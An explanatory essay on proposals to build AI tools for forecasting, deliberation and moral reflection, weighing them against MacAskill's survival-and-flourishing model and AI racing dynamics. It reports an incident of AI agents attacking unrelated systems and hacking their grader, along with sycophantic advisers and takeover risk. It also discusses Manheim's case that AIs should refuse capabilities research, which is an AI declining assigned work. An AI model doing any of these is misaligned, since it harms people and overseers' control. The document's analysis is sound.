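# AI for collective reasoning and moral reflection as a means to both survival and flourishing

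## What the proposals claim and the terms they use

"AI for epistemics" means AI that people build or use to help them form true and well-considered beliefs. Epistemics here covers all the ways a person or society works out what to believe, including gathering facts, checking sources, predicting events and arguing with opponents. Since early 2024, a small group of researchers has proposed building such tools deliberately and soon. Many of them write for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

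Proponents think better tools for reasoning would make catastrophe less likely, because much of the danger comes from unforced errors, in which people cause disasters they did not want and could have prevented by judging the situation correctly. They also think these tools would lead to better choices about what kind of future to build, because people would examine their moral views before acting on them.

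One tool that could serve both aims is the scenario planner described in Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness. A user would enter a situation and an action they are considering. The system would identify the relevant people and organisations, then simulate events step by step. Language models would play each actor, as in a role-playing game, and a "game master" system would judge the results of their decisions. The system would run the simulation hundreds of times and report how often each outcome occurred and what the turning points were.

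Suppose a government asks the planner what would follow if an AI company let its systems do the company's research with hardly any human checking. If many runs end with people unable to correct the systems, officials have a reason to step in early. Some years later, the same government asks what would follow from giving AI systems the vote. The philosopher William MacAskill points out in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that digital minds could multiply much faster than people, so they would soon hold almost all the votes. If officials learn this before they pass the law, they can still decide whether they want it.

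The planner can only describe consequences. Judging whether a country of mostly digital voters would be good takes moral reflection, which means examining and revising one's moral views in the light of arguments, facts and other people's perspectives. Forethought also admits that a scenario about 2030 has no ground truth, meaning no independent check on whether it is right, until 2030. Before then, a user may struggle to tell a sound scenario from one that is merely coherent.

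### Survival, flourishing and the two-factor model

The terms "survival" and "flourishing" come from MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays, two of them co-written with Fin Moorhouse. Survival means avoiding extinction, permanent loss of control to AI, or any other near-total loss of the future's value this century. In the post that launched the series, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), MacAskill also counts it as a failure of survival if a valueless superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, leaves people alive but without power.

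Flourishing means how good the future is, given survival, as a share of the best that could feasibly come about. MacAskill and Moorhouse give "best feasible" a definite sense: a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The two-factor model then multiplies the two quantities:

expected value of the future = probability of survival × expected flourishing given survival

A future without survival counts as zero. Value is measured as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future, so a step from 50% to 60% is worth as much as a step from 0% to 10%.

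MacAskill illustrates the model with survival at 80% and flourishing at 10%, which gives an expected value of 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. Raising survival to 100% increases the expected value to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Raising flourishing to 100% instead increases it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% does as much good as eliminating every risk to survival. At the starting values, one percentage point of flourishing adds as much as eight percentage points of survival.

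The figure of 36 comes from multiplying the odds of survival (80 to 20, or 4) by the ratio of value missed to value achieved (90 to 10, or 9). The result is very sensitive to both ratios. MacAskill gives the ratios in the first three rows below, and the rest are calculated with the same formula.

| Survival | Flourishing | Gain from perfecting survival | Gain from perfecting flourishing | Ratio |
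|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.08 | 0.18 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |

Flourishing offers a larger gain than survival when the survival percentage is the higher of the two, and this advantage disappears when they are equal. MacAskill acknowledges in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that the argument fails for anyone with a very high "p(doom)", the probability a person puts on catastrophe.

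All of these inputs are assumptions. For survival, the launch post lists some outside estimates: a risk of extinction of about 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus, 1% from a survey of superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting events), and a 16% risk of existential catastrophe of every kind this century from the philosopher Toby Ord. Extinction is only one way of failing to survive, so the two lower figures understate the risk that belongs in the model. There are no comparable estimates for flourishing. The 10% rests on philosophical argument about how narrow the target is and whether later generations would aim at it. Someone who expects most surviving societies to end up near the best outcome might say 90%. With survival still at 80%, perfecting survival would then gain more than twice as much as perfecting flourishing.

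Scale also doesn't settle what to work on. Nobody can perfect either survival or flourishing, and MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against the whole view is that people may not be able to do much to raise flourishing. The essays therefore claim only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable. In favor of work on flourishing, MacAskill borrows Philip Trammell's point that a world that needs saving is more likely to be badly coordinated, so the futures that survival work rescues are probably worse than average. A commenter on the launch post went further and argued that survival could be bad if the future holds vast numbers of suffering animals or digital minds. In the model, that would be negative flourishing, and every gain in survival would make matters worse.

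The ratio of 36 matters less for a tool that serves both aims. Suppose, for illustration, that good advisory AI raised survival from 80% to 82% and flourishing from 10% to 11%. The expected value would rise from 0.08 to 0.0902. People who disagree about which factor has more room to improve could all want such a tool built. The ratio matters more when choosing between tools, such as a system that forecasts AI accidents and one that helps people think through ethics.

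MacAskill assumes that people today have almost no idea what a good future looks like. To raise flourishing despite this, he proposes aiming at "viatopia", a condition in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. Such a society would probably have low risk, preserve many moral viewpoints and make big decisions thoughtfully. Readers who doubt that there are objective moral facts can take "better" to mean what they would prefer after ideal reflection. Either way, the proposal depends heavily on reflection, which is why there is interest in tools that might improve it.

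### The families of tool

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) outlines nineteen tools. Most are forecasters, claim checkers, personal advisers or deliberation mediators. Other proposals add AI that does philosophy or strategy research itself.

AI forecasters put probabilities on future events. In Forethought's version, "ambient superforecasting", a user could ask a vague question, such as how good British AI will be in two years. The system would turn it into several precise questions whose answers can later be checked, look up how often comparable things have happened, search for recent information, and return probabilities with a warning about where the precise questions differ from what the user meant. The scenario planner is a similar tool, better suited to "what if" questions than to "how likely" ones.

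Claim checkers help people judge what to trust. Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* describes notes that add context to misleading content anywhere on the internet, a tool that highlights sentences that persuade by misleading, and a record of how reliable a speaker has been on a given topic. It also describes tests that let people compare AI systems for bias, manipulation and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear).

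Forethought calls AI advisers that work with one person at a time "angels-on-the-shoulder". An automated briefing would assemble the relevant facts before a decision. A "guardian angel" would run in the background and warn users who are about to do something they may regret. "Reflection scaffolding", a coach that asks Socratic questions, is the closest of these to a tool for moral reflection.

Deliberation mediators would draw out where a group's members agree and disagree and look for a decision that everyone can accept. In Forethought's sketch of automated negotiation, AI systems bargain for each party, while a neutral system that all the parties trust with confidential information searches for deals they would not have found by talking openly.

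Some proposals would have AI do philosophy or strategy research itself. MacAskill calls part of this work macrostrategy research, the study of the largest questions about where civilisation should go. Forethought suggests that donors could buy large amounts of macrostrategy research from AI systems once the quality is good enough. Such work requires strategic competence, which is skill at judging which large-scale courses of action will succeed or fail.

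Some of these families of tools are easier to test than others. Researchers can check a forecast against what happens, but they have no comparable test for a moral argument, so the claim about flourishing relies on less proven tools than the claim about survival. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends fact-checkers and forecasting systems fairly plainly but introduces AI for moral progress with the words "more speculatively".

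### How the proposals developed

Some of this work tries to improve the AI's own judgement, so that its forecasts and arguments are right more often. The rest tries to improve the judgement of the people who use the AI, which also depends on whether they consult it, how far they trust it, and whether they understand its answers. The proposals since 2024 have mixed the two aims in varying proportions.

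Lukas Finnveden set out an early version of the programme in Forethought's *Project ideas* (January 2024), which already linked it to both survival and flourishing. Finnveden wanted trusted advice on how likely advanced AI is to escape human control, and help with ethical questions, such as which digital minds deserve moral consideration and when a person should stop deliberating and settle on a view. The essay's most distinctive argument is that people may agree to rely on an AI method before anyone knows which side of their disputes its answers will support, but once the answers are known, the losing side has a motive to call the method unreliable.

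Owen Cotton-Barratt, working with the research group AI Impacts, then tried to draw more people in with *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* (2024), which offered prizes for work on how AI might come to think wisely. Cotton-Barratt defined wisdom as "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors" and philosophy as seeking answers by thought where nobody can observe them. He added that AI systems with power of their own, like people, could act unwisely or act on a philosophical mistake.

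Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, August 2024) separates technical work on what AI systems can find out from social work on how their findings spread and whether people trust them appropriately. Most of the essay covers the technical side, though Finnveden did not think the social side less important. It also distinguishes "understanding", such as forecasting, policy and philosophy, from "building", such as coding and biological research. Builders usually get quick feedback and can use precise mathematics. Their problems are easier to split into specialised parts, and politics distorts them less. If understanding therefore needs different methods, developers might be able to speed it up separately. Finnveden suspected, but was not confident, that this would be good, because better understanding could help prevent accidents and misuse of new technologies.

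That idea became central to Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security*, which Lizka Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt published in March 2025. They argued for differential acceleration, which means speeding up risk-reducing uses of AI relative to risk-creating ones. When AI is advancing fast, they reasoned, developing a protective capability a few months sooner could determine whether it arrives before the danger it addresses. Besides tools for reasoning, they added tools for coordination, such as systems that verify treaties, and tools aimed at one particular risk, such as AI that automates safety research. They included AI for philosophy as a guard against "subtle but catastrophic moral errors". Their practical advice was to collect specialised data, write tests of performance, secure computing power for the right projects and remove obstacles to adoption. A team can begin most of this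 work without anyone else's consent.

The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* paid researchers and builders to design and try out prototype tools for twelve weeks between July and October 2025. It emphasized helping people make sense of complex situations and act together.

In August 2025, MacAskill tied the tools to flourishing as well as survival. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists "deliberative AI" among its "cross-cutting" actions, which help with many problems at once. MacAskill proposed building such applications sooner, getting them into wide use, and setting up an independent agency to rate AI models on whether they leave users with truer beliefs and better decisions. The ratings would depend on the effect on users' judgement, so a model that made only true statements could still score badly if it misled people. MacAskill guessed that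 society is more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much, and that governments would be especially slow to adopt it.

The agreement among these proposals is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because Finnveden, Cotton-Barratt or both contributed to five of them, counting an April 2026 essay. The 80,000 Hours profile draws heavily on Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's article but is more cautious. It suggests that a few hundred thoughtful people should enter the field and warns that some projects could do harm.

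Forethought's 2026 essays made the programme more concrete, and their tone was more worried. The design sketches, in February, gave builders something to copy. An essay on the good, the bad and the ugly in AI's effects on reasoning argued that early gains or losses could compound, because the better people reason, the better they are at recognising good tools. In that essay Forethought mostly considers human judgement, but expects the judgement of AI systems to matter more and more for how things turn out. The end point of that trend is a handoff, in which AI systems make most high-stakes decisions in place of people.

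In Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026), Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden argue that when AI does most of the work of building these tools, anyone with enough computing power will be able to produce strong versions quickly, and the difficulty will be knowing which ones deserve trust. They single out two dangers. Epistemic misalignment occurs when a tool steers its users away from the truth in ways they cannot detect, because its makers optimised it for something else. For example, an AI philosopher that learns from human approval might become persuasive without becoming right. Trust lock-in occurs when people keep trusting a tool that doesn't deserve it, because its wide use protects it from better rivals. This can happen without anyone intending it. A mediocre fact-checker could hold its place for years if it arrived early and its owners profited when it recommended itself.

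## Theory: how better judgement could prevent catastrophe

Hardly anyone with power wants AI systems to seize control of the world, and hardly anyone wants humanity to die out. Finnveden's August 2024 essay for Forethought argues from this premise that AI for epistemics could help humanity survive. Finnveden thinks many powerful people underestimate how likely an AI takeover is. People who underestimate a danger accept risks they would otherwise refuse, such as training a system before anyone knows how to control it. If a takeover happens, it will therefore probably result from an avoidable mistake.

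Finnveden makes the same argument about extinction. A few people may actually want it, but he strongly suspects that everyone else could stop them from getting the means. Even a well-informed government might choose brinkmanship, which means deliberately risking war to make an opponent back down. But he argues that countries could find a safer way to settle their disputes if it were common knowledge that brinkmanship would probably end in disaster, meaning that everyone knew this, knew that the others knew it, and so on.

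Finnveden also says his probability of takeover would "more than halve" if he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. (Beliefs are well calibrated when the events a person rates at 20% happen about 20% of the time.) This rough estimate is one researcher's judgement, with no calculation behind it. It also assumes that the people who matter already hold good beliefs, which a tool would first have to help them reach.

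### How much risk the tools could remove

Two further quantities separate perfect judgement from the effect of a real tool: how many misjudgements the tool corrects, and how many of the people in charge listen to it. Multiplying everything together gives a rough formula:

risk removed = total risk × share due to misjudgement × share of misjudgements the tools correct × share of key decision-makers who heed them

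Finnveden in effect sets the share due to misjudgement above 50%, at least for takeover. The table shows the formula's results for three sets of invented numbers. The total risk of 20% matches the 80% chance of survival in MacAskill's example.

| | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share due to misjudgement | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Share of misjudgements corrected | 20% | 50% | 60% |
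| Share of decision-makers who heed the tools | 10% | 50% | 70% |
| Risk removed, in percentage points | 0.12 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| Risk removed, as a share of the total | 0.6% | 12.5% | 34% |

The optimistic result is 56 times the pessimistic one, although no single input differs by more than a factor of seven. Even in the middle column, Finnveden's halving shrinks to a one-eighth reduction.

Doubling any factor doubles the result, and the smallest factor usually has the most room to double. In the pessimistic column, the smallest factor is the share of decision-makers who listen, so a developer in that case should probably work on trust and adoption before accuracy. Partly for this reason, Finnveden wants people to demonstrate AI advice early to AI companies and governments, though he is unsure whether a demonstration would influence them more than their general impression of how clever the models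 are. Forecasting with explicit probabilities never caught on widely among human professionals, but he expects AI forecasting to catch on more easily because AI developers already score their systems numerically and the systems should eventually outdo human experts by enough that ignoring them becomes a serious disadvantage.

The share who listen is also the crudest part of the formula, because decision-makers don't all control an equal part of the danger. Suppose any one of five companies could cause a takeover by itself, and each has an independent 80% chance of heeding a warning. The chance that all five heed it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If a single government could restrain all five companies and had the same 80% chance of listening, the warning would work 80% of the time. The share of misjudgements corrected has to be net of the new mistakes that the tools cause, so a bad enough tool would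 make it negative.

### Advisers that warn of the danger

Wei Dai and Ben Goldhaber, who both write about AI risk, have each described how good advice might change one especially important decision: whether to let AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. This process is called recursive self-improvement, or an intelligence explosion when it runs too fast for people to follow.

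Dai proposes improving AI's strategic competence. A system good enough at large-scale strategy might recognise that neither it nor anyone else yet knew enough to make recursive self-improvement safe. It could then help people arrange a pause, by advising them and arguing the case. Dai had previously hoped to make AI better at philosophy, so that each generation of systems would help people guide the next one wisely, but came to think this might be too hard. Like philosophy, high-level strategy gives AI little feedback from reality, but its aim is clearer and it builds on smaller-scale strategic skills that developers find easier to train.

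David Manheim argued earlier, in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, that AI systems should themselves decline to speed up AI progress. Manheim concedes that a company could keep retraining its systems until they complied. Dai's version relies on people instead, and a company can't retrain the public or a government. This version suits someone who trusts systems of roughly human ability but fears what comes after them. But if the human-level systems were already misaligned, meaning they had goals their developers did not intend, the same strategic skill would help them take over.

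Goldhaber argues that if an intelligence explosion really is dangerous, AI advisers will warn the people they work for, who can then coordinate a response. The argument assumes that people turn to AI advisers, that the advisers reason reliably enough to deserve trust, and that different advisers share enough common ground to check one another's reasoning. No special warning system is needed, because a system that routinely simulates the consequences of policies, like the scenario planner in Forethought's sketches, would come across the danger in the course of its work.

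Each condition could fail. AI companies have a motive to train away any warnings about AI development that their systems produce. A sycophantic AI adviser would tell an eager executive to go ahead. And if different models gave different advice, groups with cautious advisers might hold back while others raced on.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports the idea that good advice would favour caution. It argues that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably hold back AI capabilities considerably, even though delay would postpone the benefits, and that people should at least build the ability to slow down in case they need it. One reader of Dai's proposal objected that plenty of people already have enough strategic competence to see that building superintelligence now is unwise, but they can't coordinate the world. In this reader's view, AI advisers would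 improve on them mainly by having more influence.

Dai has a different doubt about Goldhaber's plan. Current training works best where data and feedback are plentiful, so AI improves faster at coding and mathematics than at philosophy and long-range strategy. It may be impossible to correct this without making AI more capable in general, which would bring the danger closer. Goldhaber accepts that the pattern has to change, and suggests collecting examples of good reasoning about vague questions or building systems around existing models to improve their judgement.

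### A threshold of collective competence

Douglas (2025), in *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, starts from Finnveden's premise that almost nobody wants the world to end. Douglas concludes that a society with enough collective competence could remove most of the existential risk that people create, though the threshold may be very high. Competence here means reasoning well, coordinating, and keeping institutions pointed at the right goals. A society above the threshold would not need to solve the alignment problem (how to make AI pursue the goals people intend) on any particular schedule, because it could decline to build systems it did not know how to control. Douglas therefore suggests that raising collective competence might deserve even higher priority than technical work on alignment.

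In the formula, every improvement removes a proportionate share of the risk. If Douglas is right about the threshold, a long series of improvements might remove little risk, and the last few, which take society across the threshold, might remove a great deal. A commenter doubted that any level of competence could be final, because new dangers will keep requiring new understanding. Douglas agreed, and described the practical goal as a tipping point past which society can keep solving problems as they arise.

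Another commenter compared AI with the internet. Someone who heard the internet described in 1980 would have expected it to transform coordination and sensible decision-making, but it improved them in some ways and worsened them in others. Douglas expects AI to do the same by default, but sees some differences. The average head of a leading AI company is at least somewhat worried about causing extinction, whereas the head of a social media company may be content with a product that harms the world. There may also be only a few people who need the best tools. Douglas guessed in mid-2025 that existing models were already good enough for uses that require everyone to have a model. International coordination and the oversight of AI companies might need stronger models, but only for a few people.

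Douglas says that the easiest way for a society to become coherent enough to avoid destroying itself is to fall under a dictator, and he thinks the hard part is staying committed to what is good. Governments would need more power to stop dangerous projects, and citizens would need more control over their governments.

### Seeing the danger and racing anyway

An executive who already agrees with an accurate forecast gains little from it. 80,000 Hours distinguishes failing to see a problem from knowing about it and still not acting or coordinating. If the danger from AI comes mostly from failures to coordinate, misjudgement accounts for only a small share of the risk, and better forecasts can't reduce the total much.

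Events in 2026 give this objection a good deal of support. In July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to back international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They saw a real risk that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Because the signatories chose to sign, they may be more worried than their colleagues. But they continued to develop AI, even though some of them direct the research.

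Amodei's own change of mind supports Finnveden's side. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that two developments had convinced him, over a few months, that the industry had to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, largely because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that judged their work. New information thus changed the policy of someone who could act on it, and a trusted forecast of the summer's acceleration might have done so some months earlier. It probably would not have done so years earlier, since Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the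 dangers of stronger ones.

The aftermath looks more like a failure of coordination. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), and later that month they signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Yet eleven weeks after the September essay, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found "no new laws, no real enforcement". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*).

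Anthropic then slowed down a little on its own, so the claim that nobody will act alone is too strong. In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reported that the company delayed training its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research would continue. Amodei also wants a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, expects such a rule to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

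Two governments could both understand the danger and race anyway. Suppose, for example, that each values winning the race at 100, losing it to the rival at 50, and an AI takeover at 0. If both race, there is a 30% chance of takeover, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. If at least one slows down, there is no risk of takeover, because the leader has time to be careful. If both slow down, each still has an even chance of winning. The table gives the expected value for one government.

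| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 52.5 | 100 |
| Slow down | 50 | 75 |

Racing scores higher whatever the rival does, so both governments race and get 52.5 each instead of the 75 each they could have had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither government has misjudged anything. Finnveden worries about races in which, as in the table, each side thinks the gap between winning and losing to the other is about as large as the gap between losing and takeover. He is still fairly optimistic that countries would find a way to stop if everyone put the chance of takeover at 20% or more. In this example, a 20% chance would not be enough by itself, since racing against a racing rival would then be worth 60.

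The result depends heavily on how bad losing would be. If each government valued losing at 90 instead of 50, slowing down would be the better reply to a racing rival, worth 90 against 66.5 for racing. Governments can misjudge how bad losing would be, so some apparent failures to coordinate are partly failures of judgement. They can also misjudge how far slowing down would set them back. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal.

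Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, shows the two kinds of failure mixed together. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not win the race to build powerful AI. Another is his belief that people can build it safely and make the risks very small. Lifland rejects that belief. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example on safety also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence.

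All three take the danger seriously and have thought about it for years, but they disagree about how much time safety requires. At least one of them is badly wrong. Misjudgement could therefore account for a large share of the risk even among people who have signed open letters about the danger, although no tool can yet check which of them is right.

Warnings also have to come from someone officials believe. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) argues that the critical barrier is that few people trust the AI industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders by October. People might also distrust an AI adviser built by one of these companies. Finnveden suggests having groups with different political loyalties check an AI system's methods, or train their own truth-seeking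 systems and see whether the answers converge. If systems built separately by opponents agreed, their answers would be harder to dismiss as one company's lobbying.

### Tools for reaching and checking agreements

In Forethought's March 2025 article on tools for existential security, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that AI could help companies and countries find alternatives to racing and commit to them. This gives proponents an answer to the racing objection that does not depend on better forecasts. Human negotiators often run short of time or have too many parties to satisfy, but automated ones could search far more possible agreements and work out what each potential coalition would think of them.

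In the example above, each government would do better by agreeing to slow down and then secretly racing, so they would need a way to verify a deal as well as find one. Suppose a government that cheats gets the full 100 if nobody notices, but sets off an open race, worth 52.5, if the other side finds out in time. Honouring the agreement is worth 75, which is more than the expected value of cheating once the chance of detection passes about 53%. An inspection system could therefore be far from perfect and still hold the agreement together, provided that it detected cheating early enough for the honest side to catch up. Late detection would raise the required chance.

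Compliance with AI agreements is hard to inspect because the evidence sits next to the secrets that companies and governments most want to protect. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest AI arms inspectors that both sides could trust not to leak what they see. In principle, such an inspector could examine a data centre thoroughly and report only whether its owner had kept to the terms. Forethought's later design sketches include similar privacy-preserving technology, meant to let people trust agreements that nobody can currently enforce. People might even give sufficiently robust AI systems the power to enforce parts of a treaty.

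A human version of this inspection has already begun. In his September plan, Amodei asked every leading company to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as some countries do for bank supervisors. He called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. Anthropic has since started working with such evaluators. AI inspectors could extend the method to far more sites, but someone has to build them, and one of Douglas's commenters pointed out that it might be hard to make an AI that others could see was not helping its own developers.

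The letter itself may have helped with a simpler obstacle, which is that people who privately favour slowing down have little reason to propose it if they believe everyone else wants to race. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed it to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Forecasts that all rivals trusted could also help by bringing their expectations into line.

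Law and politics limit what these tools can do. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination between companies face legal obstacles and would need government support. Ilya Sutskever, who also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, commented that the effort would work only if it were international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. The tools also bring dangers. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that small groups could use better coordination to gain power over everyone else. Tools that make commitments binding could let people extort concessions with credible threats, or lock humanity into choices before it is wise enough to make them.

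A commenter on Douglas's essay imagined a few factions in bitter conflict. Each is internally peaceful, well coordinated and mostly right about the facts, but is wrong about something crucial or sees the world in terms that the others reject. Better tools could make each faction a more capable opponent. Goldhaber's condition that advisers share common ground partly guards against this, since a faction that hears only its own adviser cannot easily discover its mistake. Inspection would also help, but only if the factions wanted an agreement.

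Some conflicts would remain even if every faction had its facts right. Douglas points out that some people would knowingly accept a substantial risk from misaligned AI if faster research might save them or their families from dying. Better forecasting couldn't remove the risk this choice causes, because the choice isn't an unforced error. A negotiation tool might still find terms these people would accept, such as using more AI in medicine while slowing the development of more powerful systems.

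## Theory: how moral reflection could prevent a comfortable but flawed future

A rich, orderly and well-informed society can do something terrible for centuries and still think well of itself. The Romans crucified people and kept slaves, yet they considered themselves civilised because, unlike the "barbarians", they had abolished human sacrifice. Better forecasts would not have changed their minds, since they already knew what crucifixion did to a person. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams, 2015) uses the Romans to argue that modern Western societies are probably making some equally serious mistake without knowing it.

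### Moral catastrophes that nobody has noticed

Williams calls wrongdoing a moral catastrophe if it is serious, happens on a huge scale and implicates much of society. "Serious" means closer to death or slavery than to insult. American slavery qualifies, and people who owned no slaves but bought what slaves produced share the blame.

Williams argues by induction that present societies probably have moral blind spots of this kind, because almost every past society did. Williams's parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. If today's values are the right ones, Williams's generation is the first to find them obvious, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if that generation had also corrected every remaining moral error. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, challenges the idea that history shows steady moral progress on the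 grounds that people judge the past by present values, so the past would look bad whichever way values had moved. The same objection could be raised against Williams, but if values have merely drifted, there is even less reason to trust the current ones.

The disjunctive argument rests on the number of ways a society could go wrong. Suppose someone considers fifteen practices, such as legal abortion, mass imprisonment and the neglect of world poverty, and gives each a 5% chance of being a catastrophe. If the fifteen questions are independent, the chance that none is a catastrophe is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. Williams calls this figure very conservative, partly because some errors rule each other out. For example, a country can't be punishing criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all fifteen errors excluded one another, their probabilities would add up to 75%, leaving a 25% chance of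 no catastrophe. The argument weakens if errors tend to occur together. In the extreme case, where a society gets all fifteen right or all fifteen wrong, the chance of no catastrophe is 95%.

A society can't avoid moral mistakes by playing safe on every issue. Fighting fewer foreign wars, for example, avoids unjust bloodshed but may abandon people to tyrants. Williams therefore recommends faster intellectual progress and more flexibility, so that people can find and correct a mistake sooner, whatever it turns out to be. The knowledge also has to reach the right people. Suppose a philosopher knows that killing self-aware beings is wrong, a scientist knows that dolphins are self-aware, and an engineer knows how to make nets that spare them. Somebody still has to put these facts together and convince the fishermen, or a legislature that can regulate them.

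Williams writes for readers who believe in objective moral facts, but people who don't believe in them can still worry about practices they would condemn after ideal reflection.

### Common-sense utopia and its possible flaws

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, extends this worry to the future. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer.

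The digital beings show how such a society could still be badly wrong. Suppose people own them, as they own software today. The digital beings might enjoy their work and still be much worse off than they could have been. If owning a being with moral status is wrong in itself, this society depends on slavery, even if the slaves are happy. If death is bad for digital beings, ending a program may kill someone. Giving them full rights would avoid these wrongs, but if those rights included the vote, they could soon outvote everyone else. If human values are distinctively important, being outvoted could also mean losing almost everything worthwhile. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

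Other questions are just as open. If the goodness of a population is its total wellbeing, a small population wastes most of what the future could offer, even if everyone in it is very happy. If an extra life adds value only above some threshold of wellbeing, a vast population of barely happy people could be worse than no population at all. People also disagree about whether a good life consists of pleasant experiences, satisfied desires, or things like knowledge and friendship. These views have similar implications for policy today, because health and money help with all of these goods, but they would have very different implications for a civilisation that could design new kinds of mind.

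Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that one mistake could greatly reduce the value of the future because that value may come from several factors multiplied together. They compare such a future to a life in which everything goes well except for chronic pain or severe depression, which takes away much of the good in the rest.

Suppose five independent questions matter: the treatment of digital minds, the size of the population, the nature of wellbeing, the ownership of space resources, and the variety of ways of life. If society settles each one 70% well, it gets 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of the possible value. The table shows this case and others.

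| How well society settles the five questions | Average | Share of possible value |
|---|---|---|
| All at 70% | 70% | 17% |
| Four at 70%, one at 80% | 72% | 19% |
| All at 80% | 80% | 33% |
| All at 87% | 87% | 50% |
| Four at 100%, one at 10% | 82% | 10% |

Improving one answer by ten percentage points adds only about two points of value, but improving all five by the same amount nearly doubles the total. This is a reason to work not only on particular questions but also on reflection in general, which could improve every answer.

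Forethought's own version is more pessimistic. It treats each factor as a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. With five factors, the expected value of the future is 1/32, or about 3%.

Both results assume that how well a society settles one question is independent of how well it settles the others. Suppose instead that half of all possible societies settle every question perfectly and the other half settle each one only 40% well. The average on each question is still 70%, but the expected value is about 51%. If the habits that lead a society to one right answer usually lead it to the others, the outlook is much better than 17%. Multiplying the five scores is also an assumption. If they are averaged instead, a society that scores 70% on every question gets 70% of the value.

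### If most pleasant futures are good enough

Forethought calls a moral view "easygoing" if it counts a wide range of futures as nearly the best, and "fussy" if it counts only a few. One way to tell which kind of view a person holds is to offer them a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction. Anyone who takes the guarantee values common-sense utopia at least 60% as much as the best feasible future. I suspect plenty of people would take the guarantee, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their fussier conclusion isn't intuitively obvious.

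They reach this conclusion by considering different views about value. If value grows in proportion to resources, a perfect society that filled the Milky Way would still achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If value has a ceiling, the result depends on how the view combines good and bad. Some views put separate limits on the total good and the total bad. If one solar system of happy people gets halfway to the upper limit on such a view, then one solar system of misery gets halfway to the lower limit, even in a civilisation of 10²² stars. A tiny proportion of misery therefore cancels half the value of the future.

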